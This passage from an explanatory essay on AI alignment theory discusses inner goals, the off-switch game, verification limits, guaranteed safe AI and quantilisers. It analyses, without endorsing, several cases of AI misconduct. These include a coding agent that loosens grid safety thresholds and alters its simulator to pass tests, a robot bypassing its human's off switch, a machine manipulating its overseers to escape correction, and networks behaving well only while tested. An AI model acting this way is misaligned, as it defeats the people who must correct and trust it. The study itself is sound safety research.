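None of these networks has shown a goal of its own that lasts from one task to another. Haiku planned to end a line with "rabbit" because someone had asked for a couplet, and the plan was over when the line was finished. The Sokoban agent plans how to get boxes onto targets, as its reward encouraged, and it needs a new plan for each level. Leela looks for strong chess moves.

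To show that a network has such a goal, researchers would need to find that it uses the same inner objective to choose plans in different tasks, including tasks where that objective conflicts with the instructions or the reward. The experiments on CoinRun, chess and Sokoban did not find a search and a mistaken goal together in one network. The CoinRun agent had a mistaken goal, but its makers found no evidence that it searched. The chess and Sokoban networks look ahead, but they do so to achieve the results they were trained to achieve.

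A network can cause harm without a lasting goal. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do well on a single evaluation. A lasting goal would add a different danger, because it could give a network a reason to behave well while people were testing it.

### Does a network want its reward?

Some critics think the argument about inner objectives is wrong about what training does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people wrongly expect a system trained on reward to pursue reward. He says reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

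Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but nothing has taught it to choose actions because they lead to a button press. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it repeatedly would turn the robot into one that cared about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

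One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues made the same point with their red-door example. Turner's argument therefore counts against only one inner objective, the pursuit of reward itself. His robot ends up with a goal that merely coincided with reward in training. The CoinRun agent also fits his account well, since it learned to go right rather than to seek reward wherever it might be.

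The argument is also limited to methods that adjust a policy directly, as Turner said in a note added in 2023. A discussion titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for many other reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that plans by predicting its reward will pursue predicted reward because its programmers wrote it that way.

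Language models raise a further difficulty, which Turner said at the time he had not analysed. Before reinforcement learning begins, such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward and about machines that pursue it. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the model's existing reasoning about reward, which the robot did not have. Turner has since cited this as one reason he thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he believed in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise by itself.

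### Counting the wrong goals

Hubinger and colleagues argued that most networks that search and score well will have a mistaken inner objective, because many more objectives match the reward only in training than match it everywhere. This is a counting argument, which *counting arguments in ai safety* describes as inferring that X is much more likely than Y because there are many more Xs, unless there is a strong reason to expect Y.

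Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They responded mainly to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had argued that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one. They replied with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion.

Networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition do learn to add, although there are 100 million possible problems. We would not expect this from counting the functions that fit the examples. Such a function could give any answer to the other problems, so nearly all of them are useless on new problems. Larger networks can represent more of these useless functions, yet they usually do better on new problems.

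Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their examples and fail on everything else. These networks had weights close to those that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases. Training doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit the data, so we can't judge how likely it is to find a bad one by counting how many exist.

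CoinRun supports this criticism and also shows its limits. An enormous number of goals fit the original levels, and an enormous number still fit when 2% of the coins are in random places. Yet those few levels greatly changed the agent's behaviour, which counting would not have predicted. But training did produce the wrong goal when all the coins were at the end. Training is more likely to produce some goals than others, and in this case it produced one that was easy to learn instead of the one the designers wanted.

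Testing is another point on which the comparison with addition fails. Researchers know that networks can generalise because they can test them on problems that weren't in the training data, and they spent years using such tests to improve their methods. Developers have no such test for a goal that affects a system's behaviour only when it has real power or when nobody is checking, because they would have to create those conditions to see the result. This doesn't make a hidden goal likely, but it means that the good record of generalisation covers only the kinds of situation that people have been able to test.

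Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relied more on a looser version of his argument: there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves some weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. They answered that one could have said the same about networks that fail on new problems. The claim that good scores in training don't identify a system's goal survives this objection, since several goals are compatible with those scores. But counting the goals can't show which one training will produce.

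### Goals or many local rules

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has an inner goal. They think it learns many rules that each apply in certain contexts, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as a goal when this is convenient. If so, the sensible way to predict a system's goals is to study the behaviour in its training data.

They add that an explicit inner objective might have little influence anyway. In their example, a hospital system has a language model propose plans for an operation, and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that even a huge number of proposals wouldn't produce a plot to blackmail the hospital. The system would more probably find a plan that fooled the second network, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. This is a good reason to doubt that every inner objective leads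 to scheming. But even without scheming, ordinary overoptimisation would leave the patient without the operation.

There is evidence that networks rely on many local rules. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks of Leela's general type add up the results of many shallow computations, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the same network and reports that its learned preferences for certain kinds of move, called priors, can override its look-ahead. A researcher who assumed that look-ahead decides every move would therefore sometimes predict the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expected most networks of their time to consist of well-tuned rules.

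A set of local rules can carry out a search, though. In the Sokoban agent, one rule extends a route by a square and another erases the end of a route that meets a wall. Neither rule amounts to planning by itself, but together they find a way around obstacles in arrangements the agent has never seen. So evidence that a network is made of simple rules doesn't exclude search.

### Finding a search, or ruling one out

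Present methods can find a search when researchers have a good idea of what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose two facts about each square that a planner would need, and found both in the network. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, because otherwise they would not have known which future moves to look for. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the search that matters most would be one aimed at something nobody expected.

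Each method also has limits. Moving the coin revealed a mistaken goal without anyone looking inside the agent, but somebody first had to think of moving it. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Altering the activations shows that the network uses the information in the cases tested, but the network may use something else in other cases. If a probe finds nothing, the plan may be in another part of the network or in a form that the probe can't read.

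The strongest evidence comes from examining a network's mechanism directly. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the effects of changing particular weights, and they found similar mechanisms in four other networks trained separately. But they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, even in a network that plays one game on a small grid. Language models are many thousands of times larger, and they have no board to help researchers find where plans might be. It is also hard to decide what counts as a search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser.

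No test could settle the question for every possible program, but developers only need to answer it for the networks they build. They can make a search less likely by training on narrow tasks or by penalising computing time. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a search arises anyway, a time penalty could make it more likely to pursue proxies that are quick to compute instead of the true objective. The only kind of system they say will never contain a search is a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each input and so can't handle new ones.

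## Can safety be secured in advance by a fuller goal or a proof?

Researchers can't yet reliably tell what a trained network is searching for, if anything, by looking inside it, so some have tried to make a search safe before it starts. Designers could describe what they want in much more detail, build a machine that learns what they want and allows for error in what it has learned, or refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety.

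### How much detail a safe goal needs

Marklund and colleagues use their example of a coding agent for an energy grid to show what can go wrong when a goal has too little detail. The utility company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid either trick after seeing it, but to be safe from the start it would have to rule out every such trick.

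Their first theorem sets a minimum for the information a safe objective must contain. In their model, the machine builds its objective from the message that the designers send, then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score. An outcome's true value can be at most 1, and almost all are close to 0. The minimum depends on three numbers:

- t, the threshold below which the average true value counts as catastrophic
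- b, a baseline for how well a machine does when it maximises an arbitrary objective (the average true value plus half its standard deviation)
- a, the attainability. Each outcome has some chance that a fully informed machine could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designers consider possible, and a is the highest of these chances.

For the machine's average result to reach t, its objective must carry at least

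(1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true objective. The part in square brackets is a KL divergence, here in bits.

Suppose t is 0.5, b is 0.01 and a is one in a million. The bracket comes to 2.33, so the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose there are a million sets of outcomes. The machine will be able to reach only one of these sets, and the designers can't know which. One outcome in 100 is safe. To reach the threshold, the outcome that the objective ranks highest in each set must, on average, have at least a 50% chance of being safe. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per set, so covering all million sets takes at least 2.33 million bits.

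The 2.3 million bits of information that Marklund and colleagues call prohibitive amount to only about 0.3 megabytes, the size of a 50,000-word novel in plain text. Designers who taught the machine by choosing between pairs of outcomes would have to make at least 2.3 million choices, which would be expensive but not impossible.

The minimum is therefore "prohibitive" only if a and b are much smaller. Reducing the baseline, b, makes little difference alone because the minimum depends on its logarithm. Lowering b from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the minimum only from 2.3 to 5.6 million bits. Reducing attainability, a, has a far larger effect, since dividing it by 1,000 multiplies the minimum by 1,000.

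Marklund and colleagues support the smaller values with an informal argument about the coding agent. For this agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs, and they suggest specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records.

The theorem counts only the bits needed to single out an acceptable record, not the terabyte it may take to write one down in full. If one record in a billion were acceptable, 30 bits would be enough. But the acceptable share could be far smaller. If a record has a billion pages and each page independently has an even chance of being acceptable when nobody steers the process, singling out an acceptable record takes a billion bits. The argument needs an estimate of this share for some real task, which Marklund and colleagues don't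 provide.

### Loosening the assumptions

Real preferences have patterns that machines learn from, but the first theorem treats the value of each outcome as a separate random draw. Under that assumption, a machine that learned that people dislike a blackout on Monday could infer nothing about whether they would dislike one on Tuesday.

A second theorem allows for some of this by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but knowing one group's value still tells us nothing about any other's. The minimum has the same form as before, except that *a* now measures the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

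Grouping outcomes can lower the minimum enormously or not at all, depending on how their chances of being attainable are related. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that the machine can reach at least one of the outcomes, and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. If either all the outcomes are attainable or none are, the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits.

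Marklund and colleagues use the all-or-nothing case for the coding agent because, they argue, similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But one week without a blackout can differ from another in thousands of details that nobody cares about. A machine that can't produce one version of such a week can probably produce another, so the true minimum may be much closer to the low figure.

The machine in the model also receives its objective once, before it knows anything about its environment, so the designers in the simplified case must prepare for a million sets of outcomes. If they could wait until the machine had found out which set it could reach, they would need 2.33 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the machine update its objective as it works, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

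The theorem also assumes that the machine finds the exact maximum of its score. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release, and the released model doesn't explicitly maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model could still behave as if it did.

Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a machine under limited optimisation pressure. The machine starts from the policies that looked best before anyone knew anything about the environment, and it may only shift probability among these. Some objective and some level of pressure will do better on average than no optimisation, however few bits the designers can send. The only further condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

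For example, suppose there are two harmless policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and the designers' hint points to the better one 51% of the time. The hint carries only about 0.0003 bits of information, but following it raises the average result from 0.5 to 0.502. The theorem guarantees some gain, but possibly one this small. It also doesn't show designers how to find the right level of pressure.

### A machine that doesn't know its goal

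A machine can keep learning what people want only if it lets them correct it. The coffee robot in Russell's example has a fixed reward, so it has no reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied a robot that tries to give a human what she wants but isn't certain what that is.

The robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose it believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's true value, she will allow it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

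The robot therefore has a 6-point incentive to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with any decision, getting more information first can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average if getting it has no downside.

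The robot has to treat the human's choice as evidence about the action. If it thought the switch would stop it at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and it would do better to act at once.

The game is part of a wider approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which human and machine share a goal that the machine can't observe directly. The machine learns about the goal from what the human does, including any decision to stop it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to standard training from human feedback, because that procedure doesn't make the language model treat the reward model's score as a guess that people might correct.

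### When deferring stops paying

People make mistakes, and every mistake makes deferring less valuable. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e.

This exceeds 2, the value of acting at once, as long as the human is wrong less than 43% of the time. A more confident robot is much less tolerant:

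| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which it acts at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.00 | 8.00 | 43% |
| 98% | 9.20 | 9.80 | 5.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.3% |

Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

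They also analysed a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ²s − |μ|c.

Here, s measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she will overrule the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, as long as the human's decisions track the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic. It derives the robot's choice for any beliefs and pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics.

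A wrong belief can remove the robot's incentive to wait for the human without anyone intending it. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being good, but the robot puts it at 99.9%, and the human is wrong 1% of the time. With that belief, the robot will wait only if her error rate is below 0.3%, so it bypasses her. Bypassing her gives an average result of 2, while waiting would have given 7.86. Ryan Carey made a similar point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), where programmers' errors in setting up the possible rewards removed the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

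Making the robot extremely unsure doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. Its usefulness falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Even a robot that starts with the right amount of uncertainty may lose it as it learns. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Critics describe a related problem, which they call fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it thinks it can from people, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. This may do no harm if the machine has learned their wishes correctly.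 But people need the off switch most when a machine is confident and wrong, and a confident machine has the least reason to let them use it.

The human may also know less than the machine, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Suppose a robot can see that an action is good, but the human's evidence makes it look bad. She would be rational to switch the robot off. If the robot can't show her its evidence, it serves her better by going ahead. But a robot that had misread its evidence would, by the same reasoning, go ahead with a bad action.

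Clark (2026) asks in *The Veto Variable* what a machine would do about human oversight if it were certain of its goal and the goal was human welfare. Such a machine would have no reason to kill people, but it could still gain by ensuring that nobody ever used the power to overrule it. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of a million people, 100 of whom can overrule it. If it manipulated those 100 so badly that their lives became worthless, the total would fall by only 0.01%. Manipulating them would therefore raise the total if escaping their control added more than that.

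This calculation assumes that the machine adds up welfare, that the harm stops with the 100 overseers, and that the machine sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark doesn't claim that current systems reason this way. The incentive reverses if the machine is unsure of its goal and people are rational enough to correct it. So a machine with a good description of human welfare may still need to be unsure that the description is right.

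### Why there can be no perfect checker

Instead of relying on a machine's incentives, designers could check its program before running it. But no method can check every program for every property. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the question of whether a program will stop or run forever, known as the halting problem. Suppose a checker always answered this question correctly. A programmer could then write a program that applies the checker to its own code, runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

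Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). For any program, someone can write a new one that first runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the original stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program would cause harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

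Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what a program computes, unless every program has the property or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof. Choose a program that has the property, and write a new one that first runs some other program and then, if that one stops, behaves like the chosen program. If the other program never stops, the new one never produces anything. Assuming that a program with no output lacks the property, the new program has the property exactly when the other one stops. (If a program with no output has the property, the proof starts from a program that lacks it.)

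Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no gatekeeper can stop a superintelligence whenever it would cause harm and also allow it to act in every other case. They concluded that containment is impossible in principle, but their definition of containment includes both requirements. Without the second, containment is easy, since a gatekeeper that blocks every program never lets a harmful one through. People who care mainly about safety can tolerate a gatekeeper that blocks some harmless programs.

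Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one such program, which is probably harmless. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, but mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. A gatekeeper who saw the safe open would know that the program was unsafe, but no amount of watching could prove that the safe would stay shut.

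Any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for a proof that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook did approve it, the program would open the safe and the approval would be a mistake. So the rulebook never approves the program, which searches forever without opening the safe and is therefore safe but unapproved.

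*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a measure of complexity to reach a similar conclusion, that no finite verifier can certify every acceptable case, however complex. Neither result prevents a gatekeeper from certifying the programs that people want to run. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A company can leave the Goldbach program off that list without losing anything.

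### Choosing programs that someone can check

Designers can choose which programs they build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from a limited set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps. Safety would then come from how a system is built, so nobody would have to establish it afterwards.

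Alfonseca and colleagues had considered and rejected restricting programs in this way. They wrote that engineers already verify software for jobs such as train scheduling, but only for narrow classes of programs and inputs. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would, they argued, need to run any program and take the state of the world as its input.

It is still possible to prove some things about such a machine. Suppose a general-purpose computer controls a greenhouse heater through a relay that cuts the power above 30 °C. An engineer can be sure that the heater will be off above 30 °C by checking only the relay and its wiring, even though nobody can predict everything the computer might calculate. This works because temperature is easy to measure and the computer can affect the greenhouse only through the heater. No relay can detect whether a plan for stopping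 an epidemic will have terrible side effects, so Alfonseca and colleagues have a stronger case about such plans.

A time limit makes checking possible in principle, since a gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the whole period and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Limiting memory doesn't help much either, because a program with just 300 bits of memory can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

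In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from programs built to defeat the checker, not typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software but less so about a machine that searches for programs. If the machine keeps programs that pass the check and score well on its objective, its selection isn't random and may favor programs that exploit the checker's blind spots.

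A gatekeeper can reduce this risk by requiring the machine to submit a formal safety proof with any program it wants to run, and refusing any program without one. Checking a formal proof is mechanical and always finishes, even if finding the proof takes enormous effort. Being clever would help the machine find valid proofs, but it would not help it get an invalid one past a correct checker. The machine could still exploit anything the proof doesn't cover.

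### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to apply this idea to powerful systems by adding three components to the AI. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. If the verifier can check each output, people don't need to understand the AI that produced it.

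Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also can't rule out that a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. They compare current AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

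A proof of safety depends on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan is safe as long as the model is right, and the model has at most one chance in 10,000 of being wrong at each step. The proof then guarantees safety with a probability of at least 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, over 1,000 steps, but only about 37% over 10,000 steps. The plan may be much safer than that, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show it.

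Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have checked in full rank higher, and models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics rank above those. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are fairly well understood. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines would have to learn or write the models for economies, ecosystems or human users.

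An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Proponents reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. Doing so requires accurate predictions about the world, so they conclude that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible.

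That last reply shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could check it. The dangerous AI's own model might be a network as hard to read as Leela's, or much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose that the model include a range of things a person might do, and that the system be required to be safe in every case. The wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. For example, if the model allows that a reader might do anything after reading a sentence, the verifier can't approve any sentence.

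Physics doesn't remove the need for data either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect physical theory couldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans without facts about human cells. Someone has to measure those facts, and a wrong measurement can lead to a proof that a poisonous molecule is safe.

### A specification is still a goal

Wiener's problem of an incomplete purpose also applies to the specification. A verifier can prove that a system satisfies the written specification, but not that the specification covers everything people care about. If the coding agent's specification requires only that the grid pass its simulation tests, the agent can still cause a blackout despite a valid proof that it meets the specification.

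A safety specification is in some ways easier to write than a full objective, because it only has to exclude unacceptable futures, not rank every possible one. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the machine has no higher score to pursue. For example, a machine that must keep a drone inside a safe region fully satisfies its specification as long as the drone stays there.

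It is hard to prove that a system obeys a rule containing a word such as "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. If the rule instead banned advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, researchers would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which they don't have. A developer could train a network to recognise harm, but then the proof would show only that the network hadn't detected any. A search could exploit the network's errors just as it exploits a reward model's.

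The highest level on their scale is a specification of everything people might want in every situation. That would require something close to the complete objective that Marklund and colleagues think nobody can write. Most of the programme aims for more limited properties, such as avoiding collisions, where it has a much better chance of succeeding.

### Proofs about today's agents

Developers can already prove some facts about the software around a language model, even though the model itself is too large and opaque for such proofs. *Containment Verification* (2026) does this for a framework through which an agent takes actions. As with the greenhouse relay, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's goals, because it concerns which actions the framework lets through.

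Its limits also apply to the relay. The proof covers rules about actions, their arguments and the state of the system. Such rules can block a payment above a certain amount, but they can't detect a lie in an email the agent is allowed to send. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the framework, not to the running Python code. That description leaves out timing, hardware faults and side channels (unintended routes for information). The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through routes that OpenAI hadn't intended, and a proof covering only the intended routes would not have ruled that out.

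A specification can also fail because its rules apply to nothing in the system it describes. *Containment Verification* reports that the verifier can accept a system even when nothing monitors the behaviour that matters. For example, a rule that every payment must have approval holds automatically if the description of the system contains no payments. The paper recommends also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can happen.

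*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies published since 2022, identifies the specification as the main obstacle. Programs that translate ordinary language into formal rules usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof may give false assurance. Monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature method and the only one the survey found demonstrably in production. Its guarantees cover only the next step or a short sequence of steps.

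Blocking bad steps doesn't necessarily lead to a good result, either. The survey describes a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to tasks being completed safely. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks it from booking another, for instance, each decision may be correct under the rules, but the customer is left without a flight. No method in the survey was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of people's requests and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

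Researchers are still optimistic about parts of the programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn world models that can be formally analysed, and cites researchers who measured how far a learned model's simplifications departed from the environment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area, but says that sound models of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

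The *Consensus* also describes a way to use a powerful search without running whatever it finds. Developers would extract part of what a trained system has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code is correct. This would limit what the system could do. A physicist who discovers a way to steer a rocket can usually write it down as a program, but can't do the same for the way they recognise their mother's face. Developers who ran only code proved correct would therefore have to give up face recognition and many other tasks for which they now use neural networks.

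## Can the search be limited and still be useful?

Designers who can't write down the whole goal or prove a program safe can still limit the machine's search, at some loss of performance. They accept that its objective is imperfect and try to keep the search away from where that objective fails. Samuel's cap on how far his checkers program looked ahead was one such limit. Later proposals limit how hard a machine searches, how much it may change, how far ahead it is rewarded for planning, or what kind of output it may produce.

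### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, doubted that people maximise anything when they make complicated decisions. He said that they "satisfice" instead, according to the entry *Herbert Alexander Simon* in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a simpler procedure than maximising. Someone selling a house decides that any price above $15,000 is satisfactory and accepts the first offer above that amount. The seller would prefer $25,000, but offers arrive one at a time and each needs an answer before the next one comes. Chess players similarly look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. Eight moves by each side give about 10^24 variations, but in two test positions Simon needed to consider fewer than 100.

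A satisficing machine would take the first plan whose score passes a threshold. That would stop the endless recounting of paperclips, but the threshold doesn't distinguish between the plans that pass it. The machine that was trying to prove a conjecture had a 30% chance of success on its own computer, 45% if it rented more, and 60% or 65% under its two plans for taking over other people's. With a threshold of 40%, renting passes, but so do both takeovers, and the machine's choice depends on which plan it finds first. A threshold of 50%, which a designer might think modest, would rule out both harmless plans and leave only the takeovers.

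Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised another difficulty in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer that can rewrite itself may find that the easiest way to reach its threshold is to become a maximiser, because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score. In an example supplied by a reader, a satisficer on a game show needs an expected prize of nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, then ten if it refuses the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected prize at the start is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten, which raises the expected prize to 9, so the satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

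Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and that a sensible one would prefer a guaranteed 20 paperclips to a 90% chance of an astronomical number. Armstrong's version finds both options satisfactory because it uses only the average outcome. Simon's original rule would reject the gamble, since it accepts an action only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. That makes it safer, but outside games almost all actions have some possible bad outcome.

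*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make an expected value equal a target rather than meet or exceed it. Given a target of 40%, the machine with the conjecture could rent computers with probability two thirds and otherwise use its own. It could also hit the target by choosing the worst kind of theft with probability two sevenths and otherwise using its own computer. The target removes the incentive to do ever more, but the designer still needs another rule for choosing among the ways of hitting it.

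### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected score. A q-quantiliser then picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), keeping the actions' relative probabilities from the original distribution. With q = 1 it imitates that distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to things people might do.

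The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of an action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which can be any number from zero upwards. The quantiliser throws out the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to one, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier. The expected harm is therefore at most

Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a),

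which is 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a 0.01-quantiliser's choice has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any of them.

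No other method that offers this guarantee can score higher than a quantiliser. If a method multiplied some action's probability by more than 1/q, and that action happened to be the only harmful one, the method would break the guarantee. The same limit therefore applies to each action under every method that offers the guarantee. A quantiliser gets the highest possible score within that limit by raising the best-ranked actions to it until the probabilities add up to 1.

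In the example with three answers, the bad answer makes up 2% of ordinary output and has the highest proxy score. A quantiliser gives these results:

| q | Chance of the bad answer | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

The bad answer reaches the ceiling in every row, because the search likes it best. At q = 0.5 the quantiliser still does better than best-of-four, the best setting of best-of-n, which averaged 0.844. It removes the fair answer completely while only doubling the chance of the bad one. (Best-of-n has a similar ceiling, since it can't make any answer more than n times likelier.)

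The guarantee still holds at q = 0.02, but it is worthless there. To choose q, a developer has to know how often ordinary behaviour does harm and how much harm is acceptable. If 2% of ordinary answers are harmful and the developer will tolerate 5%, q must be at least 0.4, which gives an average quality of 0.875. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate either number for a machine whose possible harms nobody has listed.

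### What wears the guarantee out

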